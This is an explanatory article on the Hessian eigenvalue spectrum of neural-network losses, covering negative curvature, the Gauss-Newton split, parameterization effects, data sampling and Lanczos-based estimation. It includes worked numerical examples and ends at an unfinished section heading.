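# The Hessian spectrum of neural-network loss landscapes: negative curvature, participation ratio and effective rank as models grow

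## What the Hessian spectrum is

A neural network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A toy network has a few thousand of them and a large language model has many billions. Together they form a vector θ with P entries. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the network performs on a set of examples, and training searches for a θ that makes it low. If we picture the loss as the height of a landscape above a P-dimensional plain, the Hessian is a matrix that describes how the landscape curves around a chosen point. Its spectrum is the list of its P eigenvalues, each of which gives the curvature in one direction.

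In the simplest analysis of gradient descent, the method that repeatedly steps downhill, the largest eigenvalue (the sharpness) limits the step size. If the step size exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, each step overshoots by more than the last. Eigenvalues near zero mark directions in which the parameters can move while the loss barely changes. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, followed such directions from one trained network to others that produce the same outputs through different internal computations. Negative eigenvalues mark directions in which the loss curves downward, so a network that has them is not at a minimum.

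### Curvature along a direction

The gradient ∇L is the vector of the P first derivatives of the loss, and it gives the slope. The Hessian H is the P by P matrix of second derivatives, with ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ in row i and column j. For a small change δ in the parameters, the second-order Taylor expansion reads

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

H is symmetric, so it has P perpendicular eigenvectors. An eigenvector v of length one satisfies Hv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. When δ = tv, the last term of the expansion becomes ½λt², so λ is the second derivative of the loss at θ in the direction v. The loss curves up in that direction if λ is positive and down if λ is negative.

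For example, the loss L = ½x² + 2xy + ½y², with parameters x and y, has a Hessian with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). Its eigenvalues are 3, along the line x = y, and −1, along the line x = −y. Moving a distance t from the origin changes the loss by +1.5t² along the first line and by −0.5t² along the second. Both diagonal entries of the Hessian are positive, so someone who varied only one parameter at a time from the origin would see the loss rise and miss the direction of negative curvature.

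Gradient descent with step size η multiplies the component along each eigenvector by 1 − ηλ each step. With η = 0.1, the component along the first diagonal shrinks by a factor of 0.7, while the component along the second grows by a factor of 1.1. A smaller step only slows the growth, as Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* Real losses do not fall to minus infinity like this, because the terms omitted from the quadratic approximation dominate further from the point.

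### Minima, saddle points and flat directions

A critical point is a θ at which the gradient is zero. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, give the usual classification. A critical point is a local minimum if all eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle point of index r if r of them are negative and the rest positive. The origin in the example above is a saddle point of index 1. The classification does not cover zero eigenvalues, which limits its use for networks because they have a great many eigenvalues at or very near zero. When some are zero and none are negative, the second derivatives alone cannot determine whether the point is a minimum.

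A flat direction is an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero or, in practice, below some small threshold. Which directions count as flat depends on this threshold, which Huang and colleagues set to a fraction of the largest eigenvalue, ranging from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ across their experiments. The loss can still change along a direction whose eigenvalue is exactly zero. For example, the function x⁴ has zero second derivative at x = 0 but rises on both sides. Huang and colleagues therefore follow each step along flat directions with a few steps of gradient descent, which undo the resulting increase in loss.

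All these terms describe critical points, and a trained network is usually not at one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, tracked the gradient while training ResNet-101, an image classifier, on the large ImageNet dataset. Whenever they held the step size constant, the loss levelled off but the length of the gradient stayed roughly the same. A longer run of 300 passes through the data at a smaller step size did not reduce it, and Transformer-XL, a language model, behaved the same way. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller image dataset, the gradient could go to zero, so the finding applies mainly to models that do not fit their training data completely. Sagun and colleagues trained small networks well past the point where the loss stopped noticeably improving and still found a small gradient and some negative eigenvalues.

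At the end of training, the network is still on a slope, usually a gentle one, so a negative eigenvalue shows that the loss curves downward in some direction but does not show that the network is at a saddle point. Many flat directions come from symmetries, which are ways to change the parameters continuously without changing the loss. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, point out that a symmetry guarantees a zero eigenvalue only at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. Elsewhere, the Hessian can show curvature along a symmetry direction even though the loss is constant along the symmetry itself.

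### Splitting the Hessian into G and R

The parameters determine the network's outputs, and the outputs determine the loss. Differentiating this chain twice splits the Hessian into two parts that behave differently. Start with one example and a network with a single output f(θ), so that L = ℓ(f(θ)). The chain rule gives the gradient as ℓ′(f)∇f. The product rule then gives

H = ℓ″(f) ∇f∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f.

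The first term contains the curvature of the loss as the output varies. The second contains the curvature of the output as the parameters vary, multiplied by the slope of the loss. For a network with C outputs, let J be the C by P matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and let A be the C by C matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The general formula, which Arjevani (2026) sets out in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, is then

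H = JᵀAJ + Σₐ (∂ℓ/∂fₐ) ∇²fₐ,

where the sum runs over the outputs. Over a whole dataset, the average of the first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix G and the average of the second is the residual term R, which gives H = G + R. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) offers another way to see G: replace the network by its straight-line approximation around θ, keep the loss function as it is, and take the Hessian of the result. A linear function has no second derivatives, so the R part vanishes and G is what remains.

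If the loss is convex in the outputs, A has no negative eigenvalues. G then has none either, because for every direction v, vᵀGv is the average over the examples of (Jv)ᵀA(Jv), which is never negative. The two common losses, squared error and cross-entropy, are both convex in the outputs. For squared error, ½‖f − y‖², A is the identity matrix. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers and language models. The softmax function turns the raw outputs, or logits, into probabilities p, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. Here A = diag(p) − ppᵀ. For any vector w, wᵀAw equals Σpₐwₐ² − (Σpₐwₐ)², which is the variance of the numbers wₐ under the probabilities pₐ and so cannot be negative.

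Negative curvature can therefore come only from R. If vᵀHv is negative, vᵀRv must be negative and larger in magnitude than vᵀGv. But R may have many negative eigenvalues even when H has none. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) rely on this asymmetry in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* when they approximate the training of a 150-million-parameter language model. They keep G and drop R, so their local model is convex and cannot fall without limit in any direction.

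The size of R depends on the prediction errors. For both losses, the weight ∂ℓ/∂fₐ is the prediction minus the target, so R is zero for a network that fits every label exactly. Sagun and colleagues argue that R is negligible late in training even without a perfect fit, provided the errors are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the outputs across examples. This assumption about the data and the model can fail. Arjevani reports cases in which R is not negligible but the Hessian still has many zero eigenvalues.

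The split also depends on what counts as the output. The cross-entropy formula above takes the logits as outputs. Sagun and colleagues instead take the probability of the correct label as a single output and its negative logarithm as the loss. Both choices give the same H and a G without negative eigenvalues, but G and R themselves differ, so a reported size of R is hard to interpret without knowing which output was used.

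### A one-example check

The smallest model that shows all of this multiplies two parameters, f = uv, and has one training target y. With squared error the loss is L = ½(uv − y)². Write e = uv − y for the error. The gradient is (ev, eu), and

- G has rows (v², uv) and (uv, u²), with eigenvalues u² + v² and 0;
- R has rows (0, e) and (e, 0), with eigenvalues e and −e;
- H has rows (v², 2uv − y) and (2uv − y, u²).

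*Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) derives the same two-by-two Hessian for a weight multiplied by a learned scale factor. The paired eigenvalues of R also occur in larger networks. *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability* (2022) finds equal positive and negative eigenvalues in the second derivatives of any linear network with one hidden layer and one training input.

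With y = 1, at points where u = v, all three matrices share the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their eigenvalues add. Each cell below lists the eigenvalue along (1, 1), then the one along (1, −1).

| u = v | Error e | G | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.5, 0 | −0.75, 0.75 | −0.25, 0.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.36 | 1.28, 0 | −0.36, 0.36 | 0.92, 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
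| 1.1 | 0.21 | 2.42, 0 | 0.21, −0.21 | 2.63, −0.21 |

The origin is a saddle point, since the gradient is zero there. At 0.5 and 1.1 the Hessian also has a negative eigenvalue, but the gradient is not zero, so neither point is a saddle. At 0.8 the residual term has a negative eigenvalue, but G outweighs it, so the Hessian has none.

At u = v = 1, the model fits its target, R vanishes and one eigenvalue is zero. The flat direction exists because multiplying u and dividing v by the same nonzero number leaves uv unchanged, so the solutions form the curve uv = 1. A straight step of length t along (1, −1) leaves this curve and raises the loss by t⁴/8, which the Hessian doesn't capture because it contains only second derivatives. The point u = 2, v = ½ is also on the curve and gives the same function, but its sharpness is 4.25 instead of 2. Curvature therefore depends on both the function and the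 parameters used to represent it.

The last row of the table shows that a small leftover error is enough to turn a flat direction into one of negative curvature. The negative direction in that row, (1, −1), is the symmetry direction. The loss is constant along the curve uv = 1.21, but the curve bends, so moving along its tangent line reduces uv and therefore the loss.

*Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (Kalra, He and Barkeshli, 2023) studies a wider version of this model, a two-layer linear network with one training example. With suitable settings, it reproduces the main ways sharpness rises and falls when real networks are trained.

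### The usual spectrum

The Hessian of a trained network typically has a few large positive eigenvalues, called outliers, separated from a bulk that contains nearly all the others and lies close to zero. Sagun and colleagues computed exact spectra for networks of about 5,000 parameters, and in several of their classification runs the number of outliers matched the number of classes. Arjevani describes this pattern as recurring across many architectures and datasets. The edge of the bulk is not always sharp. Huang and colleagues measured a participation ratio (a weighted count of the directions that carry curvature) of about 23 in small recurrent networks with a memory task. Some eigenvalues are negative, usually much smaller in magnitude than the outliers. Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout the pretraining of language models with up to 787 million parameters, with the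 most negative eigenvalue generally less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. But when Meterez and colleagues rescaled each coordinate as the optimizer Adam does, the negative eigenvalues of their model were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and considerably larger at 1,024.

A measurement of the spectrum should show how many directions carry the curvature, how much of the curvature is negative (by the number of eigenvalues or by their size), and how both change as the model grows. The change with model size depends on the measure chosen. When Sagun and colleagues widened a small network from 10 to 70 hidden units and kept the same 1,000 training images, the number and size of the outliers stayed the same. The fraction of negative eigenvalues also stayed the same, so their number grew in proportion to the number of parameters, P.

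## Choosing the matrix and the data to measure

Two correct measurements of the same trained network can give different spectra because they depend on the choice of curvature matrix, the coordinates used for the parameters, whether the measurement covers the whole matrix or only blocks of it, and the examples averaged over.

### Four curvature matrices

H shows whether the loss curves downward in any direction, which G cannot show because it leaves out the residual term R. A third candidate, the Fisher matrix F from statistics, is the average of ggᵀ over inputs and over labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities, where g is the gradient of minus the label's log-probability. F measures how fast the predictions change. For a small step δ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions) from the old predictions to the new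 ones is about ½δᵀFδ.

For a classifier or language model with cross-entropy loss, F equals G if the logits are treated as the outputs. For a label drawn from the predicted distribution p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − e, where e is 1 at that label and 0 elsewhere. The average of (p − e)(p − e)ᵀ over labels drawn from p is diag(p) − ppᵀ, which is the matrix A in the formula for G. F also equals G for squared error if the outputs are treated as the means of Gaussian distributions with variance one.

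The equality fails for the "empirical Fisher", which takes its labels from the dataset instead of the model. For squared error, this matrix is zero when the network fits its data exactly, while G usually is not. However, G depends on what is treated as the network's output. Sagun and colleagues use the probability f of the correct label, so their G is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ/f², which is exactly the empirical Fisher.

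The fourth matrix is the preconditioned Hessian, which accounts for the optimizer. Adam divides each coordinate of its step by √ν + ε, where ν is a running average of that coordinate's squared gradient and ε is a tiny constant. If M is the diagonal matrix of these divisors, the preconditioned Hessian is M⁻¹H. It has the same eigenvalues as M^(−½)HM^(−½), the ordinary Hessian in the rescaled coordinates M^(½)θ.

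| Matrix | Negative eigenvalues | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| H | Possible | Curvature of the loss; stability of plain gradient descent |
| G | None for squared error or cross-entropy | Curvature with the network linearized |
| F | None | How fast the predicted probabilities change |
| M⁻¹H | As many as H | Curvature in Adam's coordinates; stability of Adam |

Meterez and colleagues computed H and G for their 150-million-parameter language model, with and without preconditioning. The largest eigenvalues of the raw H and G agreed. Further down the spectrum, the k-th eigenvalue decayed roughly as k^(−0.96) for G but only as k^(−0.65) for H, and preconditioning did not change these exponents. A count of directions from one matrix therefore cannot be used in place of a count from the other.

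### Eigenvalues depend on the coordinates

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU layer by c > 0 therefore multiplies the layer's output by c, and dividing the next layer's weights by c cancels this, so the network computes the same function. But its Hessian changes from H to DHD, where D is the diagonal matrix with entries 1/c for the first layer's weights and c for the second's.

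Suppose a network has one hidden unit and computes f(x) = v·max(0, w·x), where w has 100 entries. In the i-th of its 100 training examples, the input has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and the target is 1. If v and all entries of w equal 1, the network fits every example, so R = 0 and H = G. Multiplying w by c and dividing v by c then gives H one eigenvalue of c² + 1/(100c²), 99 eigenvalues of 1/(100c²), and one of zero.

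| c | Largest eigenvalue | Each of the next 99 | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.22 | 0.16 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| ½ | 0.29 | 0.04 | 74.5 | 92.8 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.0025 | 1.13 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 16.00 | 0.0006 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

All five rows describe the same function, yet the participation ratio and the effective rank both range from 1 to 100. The sum of the eigenvalues does not reveal the change, since it is 4.25 at both c = ½ and c = 2. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant does not affect the participation ratio or the effective rank, because it scales every eigenvalue equally, but rescaling one layer against another changes both.

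Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to challenge the idea that flat minima explain why networks generalize, that is, perform well on new data. They proved that, for any chosen bound, any minimum of a ReLU network where the Hessian is nonzero has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue exceeds that bound. Looking at the whole spectrum does not help, because if the Hessian at a minimum has r nonzero eigenvalues, rescaling can push all but n of them above any bound, where n is the number of weights in the smallest layer. The sharpened network makes the same predictions, so sharpness alone cannot determine how well it generalizes.

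There is a limit to how far rescaling can flatten a minimum. In the example, the largest eigenvalue is at least 0.2 for every value of c. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) proves a similar result for deep linear networks with squared error, where the largest eigenvalue at any global minimum has a lower bound that depends on the data and the depth but not on the weights. The objection also concerns which minima exist, not which ones training finds. Dinh and colleagues accept that among minima found by standard training, those that generalize well have tended to be flatter. Comparing checkpoints from one training run is therefore safer than comparing architectures with different layer scales.

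Using Adam's coordinates solves only part of the problem. Multiplying a layer's weights by c divides its gradients by c and, once ν has adjusted, also divides its entries in M by c. The layer's block of H shrinks by a factor of c², so the preconditioned block still shrinks by a factor of c.

Stretching the coordinates turns H into DHD, which has as many positive, negative and zero eigenvalues as H (Sylvester's law of inertia), although some eigenvalues may cross a fixed threshold. A nonlinear change of coordinates can change the signs. If θ = g(η), the Hessian in η contains an extra term, the gradient of the loss times the second derivative of g, which is guaranteed to vanish only at a critical point. For example, the loss L = θ has no curvature in θ, but in η it curves up if θ = η² and down if θ = √η. Since trained networks usually still have a nonzero gradient, the sign of a small eigenvalue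 can depend on the choice of parameterization.

### The full matrix or its blocks

Many methods in optimization and model compression keep only the diagonal blocks of H, one for each layer, and treat the curvature between layers as zero. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tested this approximation on the language model Qwen-0.6B, using Wikipedia articles from WikiText. They drew a random vector v and computed Hv. Then, for each of the 28 layers, they set v to zero outside that layer, multiplied by H again, and compared the two results within the layer. The relative error averaged 0.94 and the cosine similarity averaged 0.31, whereas a block-diagonal H would give 0 and 1.

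These numbers also give a rough estimate of how much curvature lies outside the blocks. Provided that no single eigenvalue dominates, the contributions to Hv from inside and outside a layer are nearly perpendicular for a random v. The squared cosine then gives the share from inside the layer and the squared error gives the share from outside, so the two should add up to 1. With the reported spread across layers included, they are 0.11 and 0.89. Dropping the entries outside the blocks leaves the sum of the eigenvalues unchanged, because that sum depends only on the diagonal, but it reduces the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the squared entries of H. If the blocks account for 11% of that sum, dropping the rest raises the participation ratio about ninefold.

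The second test used a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model, fine-tuned on programming problems. The relative error was 1.21 and the cosine similarity was 0.004. Agreement was much better only in the last layer. Granziol and Juarev interpret this as strong coupling between layers. But the squares of the relative error and the cosine similarity add up to about 1.5, which would not happen with exact products, and the vectors were roughly twenty times smaller than for Qwen. Noise in the finite-difference products may explain part of the result, so the Qwen test is better evidence.

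Other work describes the Hessian as nearly block-diagonal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, found this structure in a network with eight hidden neurons, with one block per neuron. They repeat an older explanation that, with cross-entropy, the entries linking two neurons contain the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks as the predictions become confident. But the same factor multiplies the Gauss-Newton part of the diagonal blocks, so its shrinking is not enough to make those blocks dominate. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, instead attribute the structure to the number of classes. They proved that it emerges as this number grows, in linear models and networks with one hidden layer at random initialization. They suggest that this may matter for language models, which choose among tens of thousands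 of tokens.

These results do not establish how strongly the 28 layers of a trained transformer interact. Entries inside the blocks can also be larger on average even when most of the squared total lies outside the blocks. If Qwen's blocks are equal in size, they contain under 4% of the entries, so an 11% share of the squared total would still mean that a typical entry inside them is almost twice as large as one outside.

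Measuring the Hessian in blocks helps locate curvature. Zhang and colleagues found that the full spectra of transformers and convolutional networks (CNNs) looked much alike. They then split each model into smaller blocks, with separate ones for the query, key and value weights of each attention layer. At initialization, the average distance between the spectra of two blocks, on the paper's own scale, was about 0.1 for both CNNs, 53 for the language model BERT, 83 for GPT-2 and 286 for the image transformer ViT-base. It was 19 for a pretrained GPT-2. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum did worse than Adam wherever the block spectra differed strongly, including in a network without attention. The later *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) repeats the finding but does not verify whether CNNs also have nearly block-diagonal Hessians.

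The algebra of attention explains some of the difference. *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2025) derives the Hessian of one attention layer. The value block of this Hessian grows with the square of the input size. In the query block, the G part grows with the sixth power and the R part with the fifth. In a single GPT-2 layer trained on digit addition, the measured query block grew with the fifth power, and normalizing the inputs before attention removed this growth. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues, 2025) extends the derivation to a full transformer layer. Its upper bounds for attention also grow faster for the query and key blocks than for the value block.

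Measuring one layer at a time can miss negative curvature completely. Ormaniec and colleagues note that in a plain ReLU network the diagonal blocks of R are zero, because the output is piecewise linear in the weights of any single layer. They are also zero in the model f = uv, where the negative eigenvalue of R comes entirely from the interaction between u and v. If a diagonal block of H has a negative eigenvalue, H has one at least as negative, but H can also have negative eigenvalues when none of its diagonal blocks do.

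### How much data, and which data

H is the average of the per-example Hessians. Kiselev and Grabovoy (2024), in *Unraveling the Hessian*, use this to show that adding one example to k others changes the average by order 1/k. The Hessian measured on N sampled examples equals the Hessian of the whole data distribution plus a random error matrix whose entries shrink as 1/√N.

Small errors in individual entries can still add up to large eigenvalues because the matrix has P rows. In the simplest random-matrix model, the errors are independent and have standard deviation σ for a single example. After averaging over N examples, the eigenvalues of the error matrix spread symmetrically from −2s to 2s, where s = σ√(P/N). A true outlier λ larger than s appears at λ + s²/λ. If λ = 10 and s = 1, the noise reaches ±2 and the outlier appears at 10.1. With a hundredth of the data, s is 10 and the largest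 measured eigenvalue is about 20, at the edge of the noise. Real errors are not independent, and neighbouring tokens carry overlapping information, so these formulas show only the direction and rough rate of the effect.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) saw both symptoms in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, which they measured on 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the Pile, the text collection used to train it. As the sample shrank, the largest eigenvalue rose and more of the spectrum became negative. They suggest the same kind of random-matrix explanation. The results varied somewhat with the subset of text but little with the random starting vector of the calculation.

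Granziol and Juarev instead increased the data for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, from about 1,000 Pile samples to 30 times as many, and the spectrum barely changed. The two findings are compatible if sampling noise dominates in very small samples and falls below the rest of the spectrum in larger ones. The second result also suggests that sampling noise did not produce most of the visible negative eigenvalues, because 30 times as much data should narrow the noise by a factor of about 5.5, which would have clearly shrunk the negative part of the spectrum.

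Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference between the eigenvalues measured on 10 million and 100 million tokens, even among very small ones. But they made this check on the preconditioned G, which has no negative eigenvalues at any sample size, so it supports their positive spectrum but doesn't test the negative part of H. Small samples also limit the rank of G. With C classes, each example adds at most C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so 1,000 images in ten classes give at most 9,000, however large the network is. Any count of directions taken from that G is also limited to 9,000.

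The source of the data matters because prediction errors weight R, so text that the model predicts badly can increase both R and negative curvature. Using 64-token passages from WikiText, Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. They took these eigenvalues as a sign that the model had not memorized the text. They call their plot of the spectrum only indicative, because they did not know the training data and lacked the resources to repeat the measurement with different amounts of text.

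A useful check is to repeat the measurement with ten times as much data from the same source. Eigenvalues due to sampling noise should shrink by a factor of about three. Those that do not change reflect either real curvature or numerical error, which more data does not necessarily reduce.

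## Computing the spectrum from matrix-vector products

The language model that Meterez and colleagues studied has 168 million parameters, including its embedding layers, so its Hessian has 2.8 × 10¹⁶ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take about 113 petabytes, and the number of operations needed to find all the eigenvalues by the standard method grows as the cube of the number of parameters. Multiplying the Hessian by a single vector takes about as much computation as two gradients and doesn't require forming the matrix. Measurements on large models therefore compute from ten to more than a thousand of these Hessian-vector products (HVPs) and reconstruct the spectrum from the results.

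### Exact products

Barak Pearlmutter published an exact method in 1994. For a fixed vector v, the dot product ∇L(θ)·v is a single number that depends on θ, and its gradient is the product we want:

Hv = ∇(∇L(θ)·v).

The product of the Hessian H and a fixed vector v is the gradient of the dot product between the loss gradient and v. For example, the loss ½x² + 2xy + ½y² has gradient (x + 2y, 2x + y). With v = (1, 0), the dot product is x + 2y, and its gradient is (1, 2), the first column of H. For a network, software records every operation as it computes the gradient, takes the dot product with v, and differentiates backward a second time, which gives Hv with no error except rounding.

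Published estimates of the compute needed for one Hessian-vector product differ by a factor of two. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), which presents a widely used software package for these measurements, puts it at one gradient backpropagation. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (Podorozhny, 2026) puts it at about two gradients. A PyTorch forum discussion, *Efficient O(N) Hessian Vector Product with Pearlmutter trick*, explains the difference. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, the first backward pass takes another and the second takes two. A gradient takes two units, so the second backward pass alone is equivalent to one gradient, and the whole product, at four units, to two. Combining forward-mode and backward-mode differentiation reduces the total to three units. With a small dataset, the software can keep the results of the first backward pass and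 reuse them for each new v. With a large dataset, which is processed in batches, it has to repeat that pass every time, so two gradients is the realistic figure.

Memory is a bigger obstacle for large models. Granziol (2025) notes in *HessFormer* that the second backward pass doubles the memory needed for the network's intermediate results. Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), a common system for splitting a model across GPUs, also discards the record that the second pass needs. Granziol's software instead places different layers on different GPUs, which preserves the record but allows only one GPU to work at a time.

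### Finite-difference products

The alternative is to compute two ordinary gradients at nearby points and subtract them:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

Here v has length one and ε is a small step. This method works with any training code, including FSDP, which is why Granziol and Juarev chose it. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight GPUs, their version took 22 seconds per product, compared with 90 seconds for HessFormer.

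The central-difference formula gives the average of Hv along the segment from θ − εv to θ + εv, so a long step mixes in curvature from points far from θ. With a short step, the two gradients are almost equal, and dividing their small difference by 2ε magnifies the rounding errors in both. The total error is roughly Aε² + B/ε, where A depends on how quickly the curvature changes along v, and B is the rounding precision times the length of the gradient. This error is smallest at ε = (B/2A)^(1/3), where it scales as the rounding precision to the power ⅔.

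Granziol and Juarev calculate typical values of the best finite-difference step and the resulting error for two number formats. In float32, which keeps about seven significant digits, the best step is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² and the error is around 10⁻⁵. In bfloat16, which keeps two or three digits, the best step is around 0.1 and the error around 10⁻². These values are only a starting point because they assume that the gradient and the changes in curvature are of ordinary size. Using a step ten times too short multiplies the rounding error by ten, while using one ten times too long multiplies the truncation error by a hundred.

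### The Lanczos recurrence

The Lanczos algorithm turns a series of products into a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of H:

1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length one. Call it q₁.
2. At step j, compute z = Hqⱼ and record αⱼ = qⱼ·z.
3. Subtract αⱼqⱼ from z and, after the first step, also βⱼ₋₁qⱼ₋₁.
4. Optionally, subtract any remaining components of z along all the earlier vectors (reorthogonalization).
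5. Record the length of z as βⱼ, divide z by it to get qⱼ₊₁, and return to step 2 until there are m values of α.
6. Form the m by m matrix T, with the α values on its diagonal, β₁ to βₘ₋₁ directly above and below it, and zeros elsewhere. Find its eigenvalues and its eigenvectors of length one.

Each eigenvalue of T, called a Ritz value, estimates one or more eigenvalues of H. Its weight is the squared first entry of its eigenvector, and the weights sum to one. Step 3 needs only two subtractions because H is symmetric. For any vector qᵢ earlier than qⱼ₋₁, the dot product qᵢ·Hqⱼ equals Hqᵢ·qⱼ. This is zero because Hqᵢ is a combination of q₁ to qᵢ₊₁, which are all perpendicular to qⱼ.

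The weights estimate fractions of the spectrum because the starting vector is random. Podorozhny gives the derivation. The squared components of q₁ along the P eigenvectors of H sum to one, and each averages 1/P over random draws, so weighting each eigenvalue by its squared component gives, on average, the true spectral density. Lanczos replaces these P weighted eigenvalues with m weighted estimates. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) explain in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* that this replacement preserves the weighted average of every polynomial in the eigenvalue up to degree 2m − 1, and that no other rule with m points can guarantee a higher degree. Numerical analysts call such a rule Gaussian quadrature, hence the name stochastic Lanczos quadrature (SLQ).

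A run that starts from the gradient instead of a random vector shows how the gradient is distributed over the eigenvalues, so its weights do not estimate fractions of the spectrum. Podorozhny and Meterez et al. both use such runs.

The error in SLQ depends on the number of steps and the number of random starts. *Make the most of what you have* (2025), Ethan Epperly's doctoral thesis on randomized matrix methods, notes that the error from k random starts falls only as 1/√k. In a large model, though, one start averages over many eigenvalues. The total weight it gives a group of n eigenvalues has a relative error of about √(2/n), which is 14% for a hundred eigenvalues and 0.14% for a million. For a single outlier the error is over 100%, so the weights from one start cannot be used to count outliers. Meterez and colleagues found one random start sufficient for their purposes and used their remaining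 compute for more steps.

Running m steps from each of k starts takes about as much computation as 2mk gradients over the chosen data. The other arithmetic is minor, adding less than 2% to the running time in two tests by Granziol and Juarev. Ghorbani and colleagues used 90 steps and ten starts, equivalent to about 1,800 gradients. For the image classifier ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a single start took about half as long as training the network.

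They also checked their code against the exact eigenvalues of a network with 15,910 parameters. The estimated and exact densities were almost identical, with an area of 0.0012 between the curves. But both curves were smoothed by replacing each eigenvalue with a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the plot cannot show the sign of eigenvalues closer to zero than that.

### A two-step example

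For H = diag(4, 1, −1), the start vector q₁ = (1, 1, 1)/√3 gives each eigenvalue a weight of ⅓. The first product, Hq₁, is (4, 1, −1)/√3, so α₁ = 4/3. Subtracting α₁q₁ leaves (8, −1, −7)/(3√3), whose length is β₁ ≈ 2.05. The next vector is q₂ = (8, −1, −7)/√114, which gives α₂ = 208/114 ≈ 1.82. After two steps, T has rows (1.33, 2.05) and (2.05, 1.82).

The eigenvalues of T are about 3.65 and −0.49, with weights of 0.44 and 0.56. Reading the weights as fractions of the eigenvalues would give 56% negative, but the correct figure is 33%. Two estimates cannot represent three eigenvalues separately, and the lower estimate, −0.49, mostly stands for both 1 and −1. A third step recovers all three eigenvalues, each with a weight of ⅓.

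After two steps, the averages of the eigenvalues, their squares and their cubes already match those of H exactly, at 4/3, 6 and 64/3. A participation ratio needs only the first two averages, so it would be correct even though the negative fraction is badly wrong.

Both estimates also lie inside the true range from −1 to 4. This is always the case in exact arithmetic, so a negative estimate proves that H has an eigenvalue at least that negative. It does not show how many negative eigenvalues H has.

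### Lost orthogonality and ghost eigenvalues

In exact arithmetic, each new Lanczos vector is automatically perpendicular to all earlier ones, but on a computer, rounding errors break this. Once an estimate has converged to a large eigenvalue, rounding reintroduces a small component along its eigenvector, and repeated multiplication by H amplifies it. The algorithm then finds the same eigenvalue again, producing a duplicate called a ghost.

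Reorthogonalization prevents ghosts, but it requires keeping every earlier vector, each as large as the model. Meterez and colleagues needed about 750 gigabytes for 1,200 steps, spread across 16 GPUs. They found that without reorthogonalization the recurrence quickly lost accuracy at around 100 steps, whatever the numerical precision. Granziol saw several ghosts after only 25 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, although the spectrum kept its range and the shape of its bulk. Granziol therefore recommended staying below 20 steps when there is no room to store the vectors, and often used ten for the largest models.

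An estimated eigenvalue's weight can help identify it as an artefact. A single eigenvalue has a weight of about 1/P, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ for 70 billion parameters. Granziol dismissed an estimate with a weight of 10⁻²⁷ in the 1.5-billion-parameter model as a probable ghost, a spurious copy of another eigenvalue. The same test gives reason to doubt part of the spectrum of the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In the run on news articles, two of the large negative estimates have weights of about 10⁻¹⁵ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, far too small for even one eigenvalue. In both this run and one on Wikipedia text, the two most negative estimates are within about 1% of each other, as they would be if one were a ghost of the other. A ghost inflates the number of negative outliers but is not evidence against the eigenvalue it duplicates.

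The precision needed for the stored vectors depends on which eigenvalues are being computed. Granziol and Juarev saw little difference between bfloat16 and float32 storage when they looked for outliers in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Meterez and colleagues, who wanted the far smaller eigenvalues in the tail, found that a 16-bit format reduced accuracy and that going beyond float32 did not improve it.

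### How many steps are enough

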